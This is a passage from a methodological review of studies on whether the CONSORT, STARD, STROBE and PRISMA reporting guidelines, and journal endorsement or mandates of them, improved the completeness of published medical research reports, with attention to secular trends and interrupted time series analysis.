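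But this calculation assumes that endorsing and non-endorsing journals would otherwise have reported equally well, which is the point in dispute. Dilution makes the estimate too low and confounding probably makes it too high, and nothing in the review shows which error is larger. One way to make progress would be to sort endorsing journals by how strictly they apply the guideline. If CONSORT is responsible for the gap, it should be widest where editors check manuscripts. But even the journals that the reviewers contacted directly gave only vague answers about their procedures. (Strict journals may of course be better in other ways too, so experiments on editorial checking are a cleaner test.)

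Several of the reviewers also had a stake in the answer. David Moher, Douglas Altman and Kenneth Schulz made up the executive of the CONSORT Group and had led the guideline's development since 1996, and Larissa Shamseer worked for the group. They declared these ties, and many of their choices worked against CONSORT. The evidence supports only the abstract's cautious claim that endorsement "may beneficially influence" reporting, but the summary for lay readers drops the "may" and credits CONSORT itself.

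### Guidelines other than CONSORT

CONSORT is by far the most studied guideline. In *Relation of completeness of reporting of health research to journals' endorsement*, Stevens, Shamseer and colleagues (2014) examined whether journals' endorsement of other guidelines was related to more complete reporting. They identified 101 guidelines whose developers had used a consensus process and described their methods. They then screened more than 15,000 records and found 26 evaluations that related completeness to endorsement, covering nine of these guidelines. They could get usable data from 13 evaluations, which covered seven guidelines: STARD, PRISMA, its predecessor QUOROM, the CONSORT extension for harms, STROBE for observational studies, STRICTA for acupuncture trials, and a *BMJ* checklist for economic studies.

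Almost none of the differences between endorsing and non-endorsing journals were significant, though the total PRISMA score was one exception. Stevens and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether endorsement was related to fuller reporting, which doesn't mean that endorsement makes no difference. Most items appeared in only one evaluation, and the median analysis of an item covered 85 studies. With 85 studies split evenly between the groups, a gap as large as the one for allocation concealment (45% against 22%) would miss significance at the 1% level more often than not. The comparisons before and after endorsement were smaller, with a median of 20 studies.

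Part of the difficulty was that only three of the 26 evaluations treated endorsement as the intervention of interest. For the rest, the reviewers had to work out which journals had endorsed the guideline and regroup the papers themselves. More than half of the evaluations had also reworded or split some checklist items, which made those items unusable. The reviewers contrast this with the evidence a company needs before it can sell a new drug, since hundreds of journals were adopting reporting guidelines with almost no comparable testing.

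Neither review covers recent journal policies. In July 2026 Cochrane's page for the CONSORT review still gave the 2012 version, whose search ended in March 2010, so the review covers the 1996 and 2001 checklists but not those of 2010 or 2025. Stevens and colleagues ran their main searches in October 2011 and supplementary ones in January 2012, and added some later evaluations they knew of. In the short version of the Cochrane review, Turner and colleagues argued that new evaluations were unlikely to change the results, since most are small and only very large studies with dramatic effects could move the averages. They are probably right, but that also means more studies of the same design would not settle what causes the gap.

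Both teams called for experiments, but they disagreed about what was feasible. Turner and colleagues suggested sending a random selection of non-endorsing journals a request to endorse CONSORT, along with the evidence and ready-made text for their author instructions. Stevens and colleagues thought that randomising journals to endorse a guideline or carry on as usual would be difficult, if not impossible. A request is easier to randomise than a policy because editors can refuse it, but if most refused, the trial would need many journals to detect any effect on their papers. Randomising manuscripts within a single journal avoids this problem. Both teams cited an experiment of this kind, in which peer reviewers used reporting guidelines.

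## Reports of randomised trials before and after CONSORT

Comparisons between journals can't show whether CONSORT itself improved reporting, because editors who endorse it may attract or select better papers anyway. Many researchers have instead compared trial reports published before CONSORT with later ones, but reporting may already have been improving.

### Why two snapshots mislead

A secular trend is change over time that would have happened without the guideline. Suppose trial reports cover 40% of checklist items in 2000, and the share rises by two points a year because more trial teams include a statistician. A guideline is published in 2003, but nobody reads it. A comparison of papers from 2000 and 2005 will show a rise from 40% to 50%. With a few hundred papers, this gain is statistically significant, even though the guideline had no effect. If the guideline had raised reporting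 by four points, the same comparison would show a gain of 14 points, more than three times the true effect.

Many evaluations of CONSORT have this design. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2011), in *Methodological reporting of randomized controlled trials in major hepato-gastroenterology journals*, compared 99 trials from 1998 with 107 from 2008, before and after the 2001 revision of CONSORT. The later reports were 5.7 times as likely to describe sequence generation and 4.1 times as likely to describe allocation concealment. These are large changes, but the study cannot separate the effect of CONSORT from the effects of anything else that changed over those ten years.

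A third time point helps only a little in separating a guideline's effect from an existing trend. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Impact of STRICTA and CONSORT Recommendations* found that acupuncture trials reported 23% of selected CONSORT items in 1994–1995, 34% in 1999–2000 and 51% in 2004–2005. The gain was 11 points after the original guideline (confidence interval 2 to 19) and 17 points after the revision (9 to 25). Both intervals are consistent with a steady rise of 14 points every five years, so the data don't show that the revision sped up improvement. With only one measurement from before 1996, they also can't show whether the rise had begun before the original guideline.

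Bastuji-Garin, Sbidian and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of STROBE Statement Publication on Quality of Observational Study Reporting*, scored 456 papers from four dermatology journals against STROBE, the 2007 guideline for observational studies. The median score was 48% in 2004–2005 and 58% in 2008–2010, a highly significant difference. But papers from 2006–2007 had already reached 58%, so the gain is either ten percentage points or zero, depending on which earlier period is the baseline.

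### Interrupted time series

To separate a guideline's effect from a trend, researchers can score papers at many points in time, then fit one line to the scores before the guideline and another to the scores after it. This design is called an interrupted time series, and the usual model for it is segmented regression:

Y_t = β0 + β1·t + β2·D_t + β3·(t − T)·D_t + e_t

Here Y_t is the average score at time t, and T is the time the guideline takes effect. D_t is 0 before T and 1 from then on, and e_t is the scatter around the line. The last column of the table uses the invented example above, in the version where the guideline raises reporting by four points.

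| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| β0 | Level at the start of the series | 40% |
| β1 | Slope before the guideline | 2 points a year |
| β2 | Change in level when the guideline takes effect | 4 points |
| β3 | Change in slope afterwards | 0 |

The estimated effect at a later time t is β2 + β3·(t − T), the gap between the new line and the old line extended forward. The effect should appear mainly in β2 if editors start applying a guideline abruptly, and in β3 if it spreads slowly among authors.

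Bastuji-Garin and colleagues also analysed their papers this way, in half-year steps. Before STROBE, the average score was rising by 1.19 points every six months. After STROBE, the slope changed by −0.40 points, with a confidence interval from −2.20 to 1.41. Their conclusion that STROBE had not affected reporting is too strong, because the interval includes an extra 1.41 points every six months, which would have added up to about eight points by the end of 2010. Their model also had no term for a change in level. The analysis does show that the ten-point gain is not evidence that STROBE improved reporting, because the earlier trend can account for it.

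The method assumes that the old trend would have continued in a straight line, which nobody can check. It also can't separate the guideline's effect from that of another event in the same month, such as the arrival of a new editor. The best protection against this is a second series from journals that did not adopt the guideline over the same period. Scores from neighbouring months may also resemble each other (autocorrelation), which can make the results look more precise than they are, so analysts test for it and correct the model if necessary.

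### Trial abstracts in five leading journals

The best-known study of this kind for CONSORT is about abstracts, the only part of a trial report that many doctors read. In January 2008 the CONSORT Group published an extension listing what a trial abstract should contain. In *Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts*, Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues (2012) scored 955 trial abstracts published between 2006 and 2009 in five general medical journals. They randomly selected up to 60 trials per journal per year and left out the three months after the extension came out as a transition period.

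The journals had three different policies:

- *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* did not mention the extension in their instructions to authors.
- The *BMJ* mentioned it but did nothing further to implement it.
- *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The Lancet* mentioned it and acted on it. Editors emailed authors at the revision stage to ask them to revise the abstract, or assistant editors changed it themselves near the end of the process.

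The main outcome was how many of nine items an abstract reported. Each item had appeared in fewer than half of the abstracts from 2006, and the nine included sequence generation, allocation concealment, harms, funding and the number of participants analysed in each group. A second outcome counted only the five items that had appeared in fewer than a fifth of those abstracts.

Across all five journals together, the average on the nine items rose by 0.30 when the guideline took effect, which was not significant (P = 0.16), and the slope did not change significantly either. The three journals without an active policy showed no significant change on either outcome. In *Annals* and *The Lancet*, the change was large:

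| *Annals* and *The Lancet* | Nine items | Five rarest items |
|---|---|---|
| Average in January 2006 | 1.52 | 0.18 |
| Average just before the guideline | 2.56 | 0.42 |
| Immediate change in level | +1.50 (P = 0.004) | +1.03 (P = 0.004) |
| Change in slope, per month | +0.02 (P = 0.6) | +0.06 (P = 0.02) |
| Average in December 2009 | 5.41 | 2.91 |
| Expected in December 2009 from the old trend | about 3.5 | about 0.65 |

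Abstracts in these two journals gained 3.9 items over the four years, but they were already improving before the guideline existed, and that earlier trend accounts for about two of the 3.9. Comparing only the first month with the last would have roughly doubled the estimated effect of the guideline.

The other three journals serve as the second series. Compared with them, the immediate gain in *Annals* and *The Lancet* was 1.90 items (P = 0.0006), so an event affecting all leading journals is unlikely to explain the jump. One such event occurred in October 2008, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommended that trial abstracts include the CONSORT items, but the journals without an active policy showed no significant improvement.

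The study has weaknesses. Only two journals had an active policy, and they adopted it by choice rather than by random assignment. The raters could tell which journal each abstract came from by its distinctive house style. Three of the four researchers, including both raters, belonged to the CONSORT Group. Even so, the jump was large, came at the right time and appeared only in those two journals. That makes it better evidence of an effect than any comparison in the Cochrane review of endorsement.

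This is evidence more about editors than about authors. If an assistant editor adds the funding source to every abstract, the journal's average number of reported items rises by up to one, even if authors have learned nothing. Abstracts are only a few hundred words long, so they take far less work to check than full papers, and these journals have more staff than most.

### What changed in full reports

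*The quality of reports of randomised trials in 2000 and 2006* (Hopewell, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) compared full reports of 519 trials from December 2000 with those of 616 from December 2006, all indexed in the PubMed database. The samples covered all fields of medicine, and 93% of the earlier trials and 90% of the later ones came from specialist journals.

| Item | December 2000 | December 2006 | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
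|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | 45% | 53% | 1.18 (1.04 to 1.33) |
| Sample size calculation | 27% | 45% | 1.66 (1.40 to 1.95) |
| Sequence generation | 21% | 34% | 1.62 (1.32 to 1.97) |
| Allocation concealment | 18% | 25% | 1.40 (1.11 to 1.76) |
| Who was blinded | 29% | 26% | 0.91 (0.75 to 1.10) |

These are again two snapshots, one from before the 2001 revision and one from after. Between them, drug trials fell from 76% to 58% of the sample and surgical trials rose from 10% to 21%, which may be why reporting of blinding did not improve. Different teams also rated the two sets of papers, and as the STARD raters showed, scores can shift even when the papers don't change.

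In *Evolution of poor reporting and inadequate methods over time*, Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues (2017) measured poor reporting using risk-of-bias ratings of 20,920 trials from Cochrane reviews. Cochrane reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias as low, high or unclear, and choose "unclear" when they lack the information to decide. For sequence generation, the share of trials rated "unclear" fell from 69% of those published in 1986–1990 to 31% in 2011–2014. For allocation concealment, it fell from 70% to 45%. The measure is indirect. Some reviewers write to a trial's investigators for missing details, and when two reviews covered the same trial, their ratings of allocation concealment agreed only 75% of the time.

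Two overlapping teams analysed the largest sample, about 176,000 trial reports from 1966 to 2018, by machine. Kilicoglu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Methodology reporting improved over time in 176,469 randomized controlled trials*, used a program that classifies sentences by the CONSORT item they address. The share of reports describing sequence generation rose from 11% in 1966–1990 to 42% in 2010–2018, and the share describing allocation concealment rose from 5% to 19%. The share describing the treatments rose only from 79% to 88%, as it had little room to improve.

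Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues (2021), in *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*, used a different program, which predicts the risk of bias. Between 1990–1995 and 2010–2018, the average predicted risk fell from 54% to 36% for sequence generation and from 63% to 51% for allocation concealment. The program combines "high" and "unclear" risk, so these figures do not separate poor reporting from poor methods. Its ratings on these two items matched those of human reviewers only 70% to 72% of the time.

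The levels differ a great deal between the samples that measure reporting:

| Sample | Periods | Sequence generation | Allocation concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopewell and colleagues | 2000 to 2006 | 21% to 34% | 18% to 25% |
| Dechartres and colleagues | 1986–1990 to 2011–2014 | 31% to 69% | 30% to 55% |
| Kilicoglu and colleagues | 1966–1990 to 2010–2018 | 11% to 42% | 5% to 19% |

Each team measured something slightly different, so only the changes within a row are very informative. Reporting of both items improved in every row, with sequence generation improving more. Human and automated assessments both found this rise, in different sets of trials, so it is very probably real.

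### Whether the rise bends at CONSORT

If CONSORT caused the rise, reporting should have improved faster after 1996, 2001 or 2010 than before. These large samples are poorly suited to detecting such a change. Dechartres and colleagues only described how reporting changed, and Vinkers and colleagues tested for an overall trend but not for a change in that trend at any of those dates.

In *The effect of the CONSORT statement*, Rademaker, Ramakers and colleagues (2020) divided 989 trials from 64 Cochrane reviews into periods, using the dates of the guideline and its revisions. The table gives the share of trials in each period with an unclear risk of bias.

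| Trials published | All items | Sequence generation | Allocation concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 or earlier | 44% | 65% | 66% |
| 1996–2000 | 43% | 55% | 64% |
| 2001–2009 | 41% | 44% | 64% |
| 2010 or later | 35% | 38% | 55% |

For sequence generation, the share falls in every period, with no obvious break in the trend. Allocation concealment hardly changes for the first fourteen years of CONSORT, then improves by nine points. Concealment was on the checklist from the start, so this does not fit well with the idea that the guideline worked as soon as it appeared. The late improvement could be an effect of the 2010 revision or of anything else that changed around then. The four periods differ in length and the first contains only 153 trials, so a modest change in the trend could easily go unnoticed.

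Using a language model, Srinivasan and colleagues found that trial reports included an average of 27% of items before 1990, 34% in 1990–2000, about 45% in 2000–2010 and 57% in 2010–2024. They note that much of this rise coincides with the successive versions of CONSORT. However, the periods are so long that almost any steady rise after 1990 would coincide with the guideline, and the 1990–2000 period includes six years before CONSORT existed.

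Trial registration illustrates how the effect of a strong policy can appear in such data. Investigators register a trial by entering its plan in a public database. After two decades of calls for registration with little result, the ICMJE made it a condition of publication around 2004. In Vinkers and colleagues' sample, the share of reports giving a registration number rose from 0.4% in 1990–1995 to 47% in 2010–2018, and they date the substantial increase to the new rule.

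Even this change took time to appear in published reports. Hopewell and colleagues found registration details in only 9% of trial reports from December 2006, presumably because many of the trials had started before the rule. A guideline that changes how investigators plan trials could have a similarly delayed effect, which would be spread over years and look much like a secular trend.

### Guideline or wider change

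The strongest evidence that CONSORT changed reporting is the participant flow diagram, which became common in medical journals only after the guideline asked for it. *Are Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Improving over Time?* examined 284 trials from high-impact journals in 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010 and found a clear rise in the share with a diagram. By December 2006, 28% of the trials in PubMed had one. Better training alone might make authors explain their randomisation, but it would be less likely to make thousands of them draw the same chart.

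Other evidence points to a wider change. Trials have become larger collaborations: the average report had 5.2 authors in 1990–1995 and 7.8 in 2010–2018, according to Vinkers and colleagues. Bigger teams are more likely to include someone who knows what a methods section needs. In the same sample, only about 20% of reports from 2010–2018 mention CONSORT. Since 42% describe sequence generation, more than half of those that do so never name the guideline. (Authors can of course follow CONSORT without naming it.)

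Trial methods seem to have improved as well. Dechartres and colleagues found that the share of trials with clearly inadequate allocation concealment fell from 9.8% to 6.4%, while the share reporting enough information to judge it rose from 30% to 55%. If investigators had merely described the same methods more fully, readers would have found more flaws, and the share rated inadequate should have risen or stayed level. A checklist that authors fill in after a trial can't improve the trial's methods, but CONSORT might still have contributed if investigators planned better trials because they knew they would have to describe them.

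*Quality assessment of reporting of randomization, allocation concealment, and blinding* compares trials of traditional Chinese medicine in Chinese and foreign journals, and suggests that local conditions affect reporting. Between 1993 and 2007, the share of trials with adequate randomisation methods rose sharply in Chinese journals, but allocation concealment remained very rare. Both rose in foreign journals. CONSORT was public for most of that time, so its existence can't explain the difference, but the journals' policies or the authors they attracted might.

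The two explanations also overlap, because CONSORT's developers belonged to the movement that promoted registration, systematic reviews and better training, and some of that training used CONSORT. We can't tell from long-run samples how much of the rise would have happened without CONSORT, and I would find it hard to defend a percentage. But the abstracts study and the registration rule make it likely that journals' own actions caused some of the fastest improvements.

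### A baseline for CONSORT 2025

Researchers could test the 2025 revision much better than the earlier ones. The sample of Srinivasan and colleagues ends in 2024, just before the new version, and shows that reporting could still improve a lot. Smaller recent samples show the same. *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials examining nutritional interventions* covers 75 trials in people with mild cognitive impairment, of which 67% described sequence generation and 33% described allocation concealment.

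An interrupted time series, however, would need monthly or quarterly scores from before and after the revision, not a single average for 2010–2024. The same rater would have to score every report, using the same items throughout because the 2010 and 2025 checklists differ. Researchers would also need to record when each journal adopted the new version and what its editors did to implement it, because in the abstracts study an average over all five journals hid the improvement in the two that acted.

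## Two decades of diagnostic accuracy studies under STARD

STARD covers diagnostic accuracy studies, which compare the test under study (the index test) with a reference standard that determines who has the condition. For an appendicitis scan, the reference standard might be what a pathologist finds after surgery. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

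Several choices can make a test look better than it is, and STARD asks authors to disclose them:

- How the investigators selected patients. Almost any test does well at telling people with advanced disease from healthy volunteers, so authors should state whether they took consecutive patients, a random sample or whoever was convenient.
- What the reference standard was, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.
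- Who knew what when reading the results. A radiologist who has seen the biopsy report may find a tumour on the scan that a blinded colleague would miss.
- What happened to missing and unclear results.

Leaving out unclear results can inflate a test's reported accuracy. Suppose 100 patients with appendicitis are scanned, 20 of the scans are too blurred to read, and 72 of the other 80 are positive. Authors who exclude the blurred scans can report a sensitivity of 90%, even though the scan detected appendicitis in only 72% of the patients. Readers can work out the lower figure only if the paper reports how many scans were unreadable.

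### The first ten years

*The quality of diagnostic accuracy studies since the STARD statement* (Smidt, Rutjes and colleagues, 2006) compared 124 articles that 12 medical journals published in 2000 with 141 from 2004, the year after STARD came out. The average article reported 11.9 of the 25 items in 2000 and 13.6 in 2004. The paper's statistical model estimated the increase at 1.81 items (0.61 to 3.01). The share of articles with a flow diagram rose from 2% to 12%, and the share describing the severity of patients' disease and their other diagnoses rose from 23% to 53%.

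The journals that had adopted STARD did not improve noticeably more than the others, which is evidence against the guideline having caused the improvement. But 2004 was very early to look for an effect. Many of those articles reported studies that began before STARD existed, and some authors had probably finished writing before it came out.

Korevaar and Cohen's team scored a later sample of 112 studies from the same 12 journals, taken from 2012, when all but one of the journals endorsed STARD (*Reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, 2015).

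| Year | Articles | Average items (of 25) | Gain per year since the last sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 124 | 11.9 | |
| 2004 | 141 | 13.6 | 0.43 |
| 2012 | 112 | 15.3 | 0.21 |

The average number of items reported rose by 1.7 in the four years around STARD's launch and by another 1.7 in the following eight, so the pace halved. If endorsement gradually taught authors to report more, we would expect the pace to stay the same or increase as endorsement spread. This is weak evidence, because there are only three data points, different people scored the 2012 papers, and authors may have added the easiest items first.

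Korevaar, van Enst and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting quality of diagnostic accuracy studies*, reviewed 16 evaluations covering 1,496 articles. In the 13 evaluations that used the whole checklist, the average number of items reported ranged from 9.1 to 14.3. Six evaluations compared articles from before and after STARD, and the pooled gain was 1.41 items (0.65 to 2.18). Bossuyt and colleagues quoted this figure when they revised the guideline, and they called the situation "far from optimal". Most of the articles dated from the first few years after STARD's launch, so the review was unlikely to detect a slow effect. As in any simple before-and-after comparison, the gain also includes any improvement that was already under way.

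One study does look at the trend before 2003. Maclean, Stone and colleagues (2013), in *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies*, scored 300 studies of heart scans, 50 for each type of scan in each period. (SPECT is a scan that follows a radioactive tracer.)

| Type of scan | 1995–2002 | 2004–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 65.3% | 74.1% |
| CT | 61.6% | 79.0% |
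| SPECT | 71.9% | 71.5% |

Scores, adjusted for journal impact factor, were about the same in every year before 2003 and then rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year. We would expect this pattern if STARD had an effect, and the large CONSORT samples never showed it so clearly. But STARD applied equally to SPECT studies, which did not improve. Cardiac MRI and CT were also younger techniques than SPECT in the 1990s, and research on them may have been maturing anyway. A journal's impact factor was a better predictor of completeness than whether the journal mentioned STARD to its authors.

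Many of the people who evaluated STARD had also worked on it, so they had no obvious reason to play down its success. Korevaar and Cohen, who were helping to revise it, wrote that they had expected major improvements to follow automatically from the attention journals gave the guideline.

### After the 2015 revision

In *Reporting of imaging diagnostic accuracy studies with focus on MRI subgroup*, Hong and colleagues (2017) applied the revised list to 142 studies published in imaging journals in 2016. The studies reported an average of 16.6 of the 30 items, or 55%. Fewer than a third reported where they took place, or whether assessors of the reference standard were blinded. Sample size calculations, study protocols and registration, all new to the list, were also rarely reported.

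The largest synthesis since then combined 14 reviews, covering 1,115 studies, and found average adherence of 53.2% (45.9 to 60.5). Korevaar's review had found a median of 12.8 out of 25 items under the old list, or 51%. Because the checklist changed, these two percentages can't show whether reporting improved over the decade.

By one count, nine of the 30 items in the 2015 list are new. A paper that meets 11 of the 21 older items (52%) would score 37% on the full list if it met none of the new items and 67% if it met all nine. Some of the new items are very easy to meet. In a sample of 114 studies from the journal *European Radiology*, every paper had a structured abstract and a funding statement. Others are very hard, and only one of the 114 papers gave a registration number. The mix of easy and hard additions therefore affects the new percentage as much as any change in authors' habits.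 The two syntheses also covered different mixes of medical fields, and their source reviews counted items and sub-items differently. Given these differences, reporting could have improved or worsened between the two syntheses.

The average of 53.2% is also less informative than its confidence interval suggests. The 14 reviews' averages ranged from 29% to 71%, with an I² of 99.4%, so almost none of the spread between them is due to chance. I² does not measure how wide the spread is, though, and because a review of 100 papers estimates its average quite precisely, even moderate differences between reviews can push I² close to 100%.

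The estimated standard deviation of the true averages in the analysis is about 14 percentage points. So although the mean of all such reviews probably lies between 45.9% and 60.5%, the next review in a particular field could easily find anything from about 25% to 80%.

Some of that spread follows the subject matter:

| Field | Average adherence (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic imaging | 61.7% (56.8 to 66.6) |
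| Laboratory tests and biomarkers | 48.5% (33.5 to 63.4) |
| Other fields | 39.4% (23.9 to 54.9) |

Imaging journals may have adopted STARD more widely, or imaging researchers may already be in the habit of describing their equipment and procedures more fully. Differences in scoring probably contribute too, because one review dropped an item that couldn't be judged and another counted each part of an item separately.

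The synthesis found no significant change in adherence over time (P = .28), but this is weak evidence of stagnation. Each of the 14 data points is the average of one review, often covering several years of publications, and reviews of later papers may cover a different field. A real improvement of a few points would be hard to detect when reviews differ by 40 points. None of the reviews supplied data to compare papers from before and after the 2015 revision.

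### From endorsement to a mandate

More journals now endorse STARD. Korevaar and Cohen counted more than 200 endorsing journals in 2015, and EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* now puts the number above 300. But many leading journals still don't mention it. *Increased endorsement of TRIPOD and other reporting guidelines*, a survey of instructions to authors at high-impact medical journals, found that the number mentioning STARD rose from 82 (24%) in 2017 to 111 (33%) in 2022. Authors rarely cite it either. Of the 74 bedside ultrasound studies that Prager and colleagues scored, five did so in their methods, and those five reported more items than the rest.

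Journals that endorse STARD tend to publish somewhat fuller reports. In the 2016 imaging sample, studies in journals that had adopted STARD reported 17.5 items, compared with 16.4 in other journals. The difference between higher-impact and lower-impact journals was about the same, 17.2 compared with 16.0. As with CONSORT, this comparison can't separate the effect of a journal's policy from the effect of its prestige, and the review by Stevens and colleagues had too little data on STARD to do so either.

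Two radiology journals provide a better test because each one changed its policy. *Radiology* had endorsed STARD since its publication, and in February 2016 it made reporting checklists mandatory for all original research. *European Radiology* began encouraging authors to follow STARD in mid-2017 but did not require it. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy*, scored studies that *European Radiology* published in 2015 and 2019. The same two raters then scored *Radiology* for the same years, using the same 29 items. (They left out the rationale for the reference standard, because they could not tell whether authors had forgotten it or had no alternative to discuss.)

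| | *European Radiology*, 2015 | *European Radiology*, 2019 | *Radiology*, 2015 | *Radiology*, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on STARD | Not yet encouraged | Encouraged | Recommended | Mandatory |
| Studies | 42 | 72 | 39 | 27 |
| Items reported (of 29) | Mean 15.1 | Mean 16.3 | Median 18.0 | Median 19.5 |
| Flow diagram | 21% | 50% | 38% | 96% |
| How patients were sampled | 45% | 54% | 56% | 93% |
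| Patients' baseline characteristics | 55% | 61% | 62% | 93% |
| Objectives and hypotheses | 14% | 15% | 31% | 59% |

*Radiology* was about three items ahead in 2019, and most of that lead already existed in 2015, before either journal changed its policy. The raters suggested that *Radiology*'s mandate might explain the lead, but the changes within each journal are more informative. *European Radiology* gained 1.2 items and *Radiology* gained 2.2 (1.2 to 3.3), a larger difference than the medians in the table show. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the 95% interval for *Radiology*'s extra one-item gain at about −0.4 to 2.4 items, so the mandate may have added a useful amount to the total score or nothing.

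Neither gain isolates the effect of a policy, because there is no comparison journal that left its policy unchanged. If reporting was already improving at the pace seen in the 12 journals after 2004, or in the cardiac studies after 2003, it would have risen by 1 to 1.7 items on this scale in four years. That would account for most or all of the gain in *European Radiology* and roughly half or more of the gain in *Radiology*. The revised checklist may also have contributed, since it appeared in October 2015, too late for nearly all the authors in the earlier samples to use.

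Individual items make a stronger case for the mandate. The share of papers with a flow diagram rose from 38% to 96% in *Radiology*, but reached only 50% in *European Radiology*, where STARD was encouraged. A background trend is unlikely to explain *Radiology*'s increase in four years. The other three items in the table also rose by about 30 percentage points or more in *Radiology* and by less than 10 in *European Radiology*. They were chosen for the table because they improved so much under the mandate, so the table exaggerates the contrast. Even so, the increases in these three items, flow diagrams and registration (3% to 19%) add up to 1.7 items per paper, about three quarters of *Radiology*'s net gain.

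Authors can easily add a flow diagram after a study is over, and editors can easily see whether it is there. Reporting was weaker on the items about missing and unclear results. In *Radiology*, authors explained their handling of these results less often in 2019 than in 2015, and fewer than a third did so even with a mandatory checklist. In *European Radiology*, the share of papers addressing unclear results fell from 17% to 6%, and the share addressing missing data from 29% to 25%. These declines involve only a handful of papers and may be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

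Papers also reported the reference standard less fully than the index test. Nearly all the 2019 papers in *European Radiology* described the index test in enough detail to repeat it, but only 44% did the same for the reference standard, compared with 45% in 2015. About a quarter of the 2019 papers stated whether the people assessing the reference standard knew the index test results.

Only three of the 27 *Radiology* papers from 2019 explained their sample size. Authors can't add this explanation when writing up a study if they never calculated a sample size, but a mandate could still help if investigators see the checklist while planning. Reporting in *Radiology* improved by 3.3 items (1.6 to 5.0) for prospective studies, in which investigators planned the data collection in advance, and by 1.4 items (−0.1 to 2.9) for retrospective ones. This difference is consistent with the checklist helping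 at the planning stage, though the intervals overlap considerably.

Ordinary peer review doesn't make reports complete either. Kazi, Frank and colleagues, in *Association of Peer Review With Completeness of Reporting*, compared the submitted and published versions of 84 accuracy studies from three imaging journals, one of them *European Radiology*. The average rose from 16.67 to 17.47 items of STARD 2015, a gain of 0.80 (0.25 to 1.17). Because the study compared two versions of each paper, neither the rejection of other papers nor differences between authors can explain the gain. The largest improvements were in statements about funding and the role of funders.

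Abstracts did not improve. Kazi and colleagues scored them against STARD for Abstracts, a separate 11-item list, and found an average of 5.28 items at submission and 5.25 at publication. They also scored each paper on whether it gave the information needed for QUADAS-2, the standard tool for judging risk of bias in accuracy studies. That score was 6.08 before peer review and 6.11 after.

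## Systematic reviews after PRISMA 2009 and PRISMA 2020

Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of studies into one estimate. Reviewers make choices at every stage, and some can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose reviewers find 1,200 records about a painkiller, include nine trials and conclude that the drug works. To check this, a reader needs the search strategy (the exact search terms and how the reviewers combined them), because a search without the drug's brand name may miss trials. The reader also needs to know how the reviewers selected trials and which ones they rejected at the last stage, in case they dropped two unfavourable trials for a weak reason. A protocol written in advance shows whether they planned to measure pain at four weeks or chose that date after seeing the results. An account of the risk-of-bias assessment shows how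 they judged each trial and whether more than one person did so. With the data, the reader can repeat the calculation and catch slips, such as a standard error entered as a standard deviation.

Cynthia Mulrow examined 50 medical review articles from 1985 and 1986, and only one clearly specified its methods for identifying, selecting and appraising studies. QUOROM, PRISMA's predecessor, followed in 1999. When Page and colleagues revised PRISMA in 2020, they wrote that observational studies had linked use of the 2009 version with more complete reporting. The evidence for even this modest claim is weak.

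### Which items reviews report

Page and Moher (2017), in *Evaluations of the uptake and impact of the Preferred Reporting Items*, mapped the research on PRISMA up to July 2017. They found 100 studies, 57 of which had scored reviews against the checklist. Those 57 studies covered 6,487 reviews, including 2,382 identifiable as published in 2010 or later.

More than 80% of the later reviews met each of 12 items on PRISMA's 27-item checklist. Most of these items are easy to report, such as the title, the objectives and the characteristics of the included studies. The 12 also include the results of study selection, usually shown in a flow diagram. Fewer than 67% of reviews met each of nine other items, among them the full search strategy, the risk-of-bias assessment of individual studies and the source of funding. The item on protocols and registration had the lowest rate, at 21%.

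Page and Moher could not compare reviews from before and after PRISMA because most of the 57 studies pooled the two periods. The later reviews scored higher on nearly every item than the whole set did, but reporting that was already improving before PRISMA would have produced the same result.

Page and Moher also found eight studies of whether journals that endorse PRISMA publish more complete reviews. In six, endorsement meant recommending or encouraging PRISMA in the instructions to authors, and in the other two the journals asked for a completed checklist. Page and Moher did not pool the results, but Stevens and colleagues had earlier pooled three such studies and found a higher total score in endorsing journals. Page and Moher expected little from either policy because they considered both weak. They were surprised that nobody had run a prospective controlled study of PRISMA.

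### Network meta-analyses before and after their own guideline

An ordinary meta-analysis compares two treatments, while a network meta-analysis compares several at once, including pairs that no trial has tested against each other. If trials have compared drug A with drug B, and drug B with drug C, reviewers can estimate how A compares with C. This works only if the trials are similar enough. When a pair has been compared both directly and indirectly, reviewers should check that the results agree, which is called testing for inconsistency.

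In June 2015, a PRISMA extension for network meta-analyses added five items to the usual 27, including a diagram of the network and the methods and results of the inconsistency tests. Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues (2021), in *Do reporting guidelines have an impact?*, scored 1,144 network meta-analyses from 2013 to mid-2018 on a 49-point scale, which they made by splitting items with several parts.

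| | 2013–2015 | 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Network meta-analyses | 389 | 755 |
| Mean score (of 49) | 31.3 | 32.6 |
| Mean on the original PRISMA items (of 27) | 19.58 | 19.88 |
| Gain per year within the period (of 49) | 0.96 (0.32 to 1.59) | 0.53 (0.02 to 1.04) |
| Gain per year on the five new items | 0.32 (0.14 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.33) |
| Share in journals endorsing PRISMA | 23% | 11% |

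The later reviews scored 1.25 points higher (0.59 to 1.91), which is statistically significant but less than the earlier trend would predict. They came out about 2.8 years after the earlier reviews on average, so at the earlier trend of 0.96 points a year, they would have scored 2.7 points higher even if the extension had no effect. The estimate of that trend is imprecise, so it may simply have continued, but there is no sign that it sped up. The yearly averages also fluctuate, and the drop from 33.0 in 2016 to 31.2 in 2017 was larger than the difference between the two periods.

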